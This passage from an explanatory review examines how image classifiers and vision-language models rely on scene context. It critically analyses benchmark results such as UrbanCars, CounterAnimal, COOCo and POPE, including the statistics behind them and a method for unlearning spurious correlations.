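Large models often differ from small ones in training data and design, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 groups of such models, which gave 26 pairs. On average, the larger model in a pair was 2.6 points better on ImageNet, 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars.

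The UrbanCars average combines model families whose results differed. In all five groups of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by 19.5 points on average. In the six other groups, the largest model did better than the smallest by 5.6 to 7.6 points in four, the same in one and worse by 45.6 points in one. These results don't show that size generally increases reliance on context. Something about the larger SigLIP models may make them do badly on this test.

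The test may also be unstable. One CLIP-type model improved from 46.1% to 76.8% in a higher-resolution version, but the same change lowered a larger model in its family from 52.0% to 31.2%. Judging by the percentages, each of the eight groups contains about 250 pictures, so sampling error should be only about three points.

One possible cause is a general preference for one of the two labels. A model that ignored the surroundings but called too many cars "country" might be right on 95% of country cars and 45% of urban ones. Its worst-group accuracy would be 45%, worse than guessing, even though context had no effect. Small changes in the model or the prompt wording could easily shift such a preference. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. If the 194 models were independent, a correlation that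 large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A breakdown by type of picture gives better evidence about context, because it stays within one dataset:

| Surroundings of the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Accompanying object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

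Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models become better at exploiting context, which helps when the cues match but is unreliable when they conflict. The correlations between model size and performance fit this reading, but they are all positive, so larger models tended to do better even when both cues were misleading. The correlation weakens more when the accompanying object conflicts than when the background does, so a test that changes only the background could miss much of the problem.

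The evidence that better training data helps is also mixed. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered collection DFNDR-2B average 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point difference to filtering alone, but the two groups of models also differ in design. In another comparison from their results, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered data gave much higher accuracy on ImageNet (77.3% compared with 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% compared with 52.7%).

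The correlation with the amount of data is similarly hard to interpret, because many of the largest collections are also filtered or belong to a single model family. Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B is cleaner, because the larger set adds more data of the same kind. Moving to LAION-2B raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 52.0% to 66.0% for ViT-B/32, but only from 66.4% to 67.2% for ViT-B/16.

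### How the three measures can disagree

The three benchmarks include models of the same sizes trained on LAION-2B, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Model | CounterAnimal gap, points | COVAR, background's share of errors on shrunken objects | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 35.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 33.8% | 48.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 32.7% | 78.4% |

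The largest model does best on all three. But the gap falls by a third, the error share hardly changes, and worst-group accuracy drops by 24 points before recovering. The pictures differ, and so do the quantities measured. Even on the same pictures, a gap and an error share could move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Per 100 pictures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
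| Errors on usual backgrounds | 30 | 12 |
| Errors on unusual backgrounds | 50 | 22 |
| Gap | 20 | 10 |
| Background-driven errors on unusual backgrounds | 10 | 7 |
| Their share of errors on unusual backgrounds | 20% | 32% |

The large model has half the gap and makes fewer background-driven errors, but they make up a larger share of its errors. This share rises whenever total errors fall proportionally faster than background-driven errors. A high share in a large model can therefore mean that training has fixed the other mistakes first.

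A rank correlation discards the size of every difference. For n models without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between model i's rank in size and its rank in accuracy. Three models that scored 60.0%, 60.1% and 60.2% in order of size would have a correlation of 1, even though size made no practical difference. Adding the fourth LAION-2B model in Sarridis and colleagues' series gives UrbanCars accuracies of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Their correlation with size is only 0.4, although the largest model is the best. A correlation near zero across 194 models is therefore compatible with a benefit in some families and a loss in others.

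None of these measures isolates how much a model relies on context. A more direct test would repeat Rubinstein and colleagues' grey-background comparison across several model sizes.

### Early models that answer in sentences

Many newer vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes an answer. These models can reason about a picture in words, but they may also learn from text which objects usually appear in which places.

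Wang and colleagues tested two early large vision-language models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. To save computation, they gave each model 20 candidate labels instead of 1,000. MiniGPT4 was right on 48.0% of the easy pictures and 39.7% of the hard ones, a gap of 8.3 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%, a gap of 10.0 points.

The table of these results also lists CLIP models, supposedly with the same 20 labels, but their figures are the same as those given elsewhere for 1,000 labels. The correct figures are in the paper's appendix. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, scored 86.4% and 72.1% with 20 labels, a gap of 14.3 points, instead of the 85.4% and 70.3% in the main table. The mistake doesn't change the overall comparison.

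The smaller gaps of the two sentence-writing models are weak evidence of robustness, since both models were much less accurate. If OpenAI's CLIP lost 44% of its correct answers at random, for instance because it replied in the wrong format, it would score 48.0% and 40.1%, almost exactly MiniGPT4's results, with no change in how it used the background. LLaVA's gap was 25% of its accuracy on easy pictures, compared with 17% for OpenAI's CLIP.

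### Naming objects in scenes where they don't belong

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) later tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters. They edited photographs to replace one object with another that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one office picture, they replaced a laptop with a large piece of ham. They gave each model the object's coordinates and asked it to name the object.

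Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 80% both for the original objects and when the editor replaced an object with a new one of the same kind, so the editing itself did little harm. Accuracy fell to about 50% for different objects that fitted the scene, and to about 40% for those that fitted moderately or badly. The difference between objects that fitted well and those that didn't was therefore only about 10 points, while the other 30 points of the drop occurred even when the new object suited the scene. These different objects came from a wider range and may have been harder to name in the expected words.

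Merlo and colleagues then added visual noise to either the object or its surroundings. Accuracy on objects that fit the scene badly rose steadily as noise hid more of the surroundings, which is good evidence that the scene had been distracting the models. For the other objects, moderate noise in the surroundings helped most. It helped even when the scene suited the object, so part of the benefit probably came from making the object stand out.

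When moderate noise covered the object instead, the models still named the original object about half the time, but they almost never named a replacement, even one that fitted the scene. This suggests that they were naming the most typical object for the place. In an office, for example, they would answer "laptop" whether the noise covered a laptop or a ham. The effect of scene fit also appeared in VISIONS, a separate set of real photographs, so it isn't limited to edited pictures.

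Larger commercial models also do worse on strange pictures. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated pictures such as a wooden boat in a bathroom and asked six multiple-choice questions about each. A model received credit for a picture only if it answered all six correctly. These are the results for ordinary pictures and for those with an object in an unlikely setting, in per cent:

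| Model | Ordinary pictures | Object in an unlikely setting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 62.3 |

People scored 96% on the full set of strange pictures, which also included impossible sizes, colours and physics. GPT-4.1 did best of the eight models tested, but Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, outperformed GPT-4o, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

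Scoring by picture makes the drop look larger than scoring by question would. If errors on the six questions were independent, GPT-4.1 would need to answer about 97.5% of questions correctly to score 86.1%, and about 92.4% to score 62.3%. The drop of 24 points per picture would then correspond to about five points per question.

The two sets of questions also differ. For ordinary pictures, Lin and colleagues replaced the question about the strange feature with a common-sense question. On average, the models answered more than 95% of those correctly even when the picture was only noise. Ordinary pictures therefore had one very easy question out of six that strange pictures lacked, which accounts for part of the drop. Some pictures also contained several kinds of strangeness, so the "unlikely setting" column doesn't isolate the effect of context.

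*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the leading models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on generated examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen in training but lowered their overall performance. Several corrections for CLIP produced the same kind of trade-off.

### A newer model that uses more context

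*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with a newer model, InternVL3.5-14B. Removing the background made LLaVA better at naming objects and InternVL worse, although InternVL was more accurate both with and without the background.

The design of the test probably explains part of InternVL's loss. The eight answer choices for each question were the correct object and one typical object from each of seven other kinds of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could choose "toaster" by elimination, without identifying the toaster. Both models recognised the full scene at least 96% of the time, so both could do this. InternVL may have been better at it, which would make its use of context a strength on this test.

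The study also tested the association in the other direction, by showing the models a single object on a grey background and asking which of eight scenes it belonged in. LLaVA chose the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of the wrong answers were plausible, since the scores rose to about 85% when any scene in which the object appeared in the dataset counted as correct. Objects found mostly in one kind of scene were the most informative.

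When the models named the object wrongly, LLaVA still chose the right scene in 41.8% of cases and InternVL in 31.0%. The models may therefore infer the scene from features such as the object's shape or material, without relying on its name. If so, correcting a model's associations between object names and scenes might not remove all of the object's influence on scene predictions.

### Reporting objects that are absent

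Models that write answers can report an object that isn't in the picture, an error that is harder to see in a classifier with a fixed list of labels. For example, a model shown an empty road might answer "yes" when asked whether there is a truck. *ORIC* (2025) studied recognition in unexpected scenes and found that leading models still had difficulty, and that one of their errors was reporting objects that the scene suggested but did not contain.

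*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* more systematically separates the evidence an object provides from the evidence its surroundings provide. It sorts pictures into four groups, according to whether the object and a typical context cue are each present, and asks models whether the object is there. The table gives results for three models before any correction, all as percentages. The middle columns give accuracy on this test, and the last gives the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object.

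| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4 | 32.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 46.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 47.5 | 36.2 |

Both Qwen models did better than the older LLaVA. But Qwen3.5, the newest of the three, beat Qwen3-VL only in worst-group accuracy, by 1.2 points. Each question had two possible answers, and all three models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on their worst group.

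Another test used pictures that kept an object's usual context but didn't show the object. An unnamed baseline model still reported the object in 61.2% of pictures where a mask covered it, 64.8% where an editor had painted it out, and 56.0% where only a related cue was present. The 61.2% figure may overstate the influence of context, because a mask can leave the object's outline visible. The 56.0% figure is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on removing an object from the picture.

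To show that context caused these errors, the false reports need to be compared with those on pictures without a suggestive context. The same paper's results on POPE, a standard test of whether models report absent objects, allow a rough comparison. If half the questions concern objects that are present, the overall rate of "yes" answers Y is the average of the rates for present objects (R) and absent ones (F), so

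$$F=2Y-R$$

For LLaVA-1.6, Y was 37.3% and R was 54.5%, which gives a false-report rate of 20.1%. The same calculation gives 22.5% for Qwen3-VL and 19.0% for Qwen3.5. These results are for the version of POPE that chooses absent objects at random, so the scene usually gives less reason to expect them. False reports were about two and a half to three times as common when the context suggested the object. This ratio is approximate because the two tests use different pictures.

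The paper's correction trains a model to keep answers based on the object and to unlearn those based on context alone. It reduced false reports in the object-absent test to between 12% and 23%. Worst-group accuracy, which also covers pictures where the object is present, rose to about 60% for all three models, which suggests they did not simply learn to answer "no" more often. On 2,400 questions about spurious cues, the strongest version of the correction fixed 464 of LLaVA-1.6's wrong answers and turned 18 correct ones into errors. These results suggest that much of the models' reliance on context in these tests was unnecessary for answering correctly.

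The strongest commercial model with reported scores in these tests is GPT-4.1, and the newest open model is Qwen3.5-9B. A limited search found no published test that measures how well the leading models of late 2026 recognize objects out of context, or how often context leads them to report absent objects. Results from models a year or more old are a poor basis for estimating the leading models' error rates.
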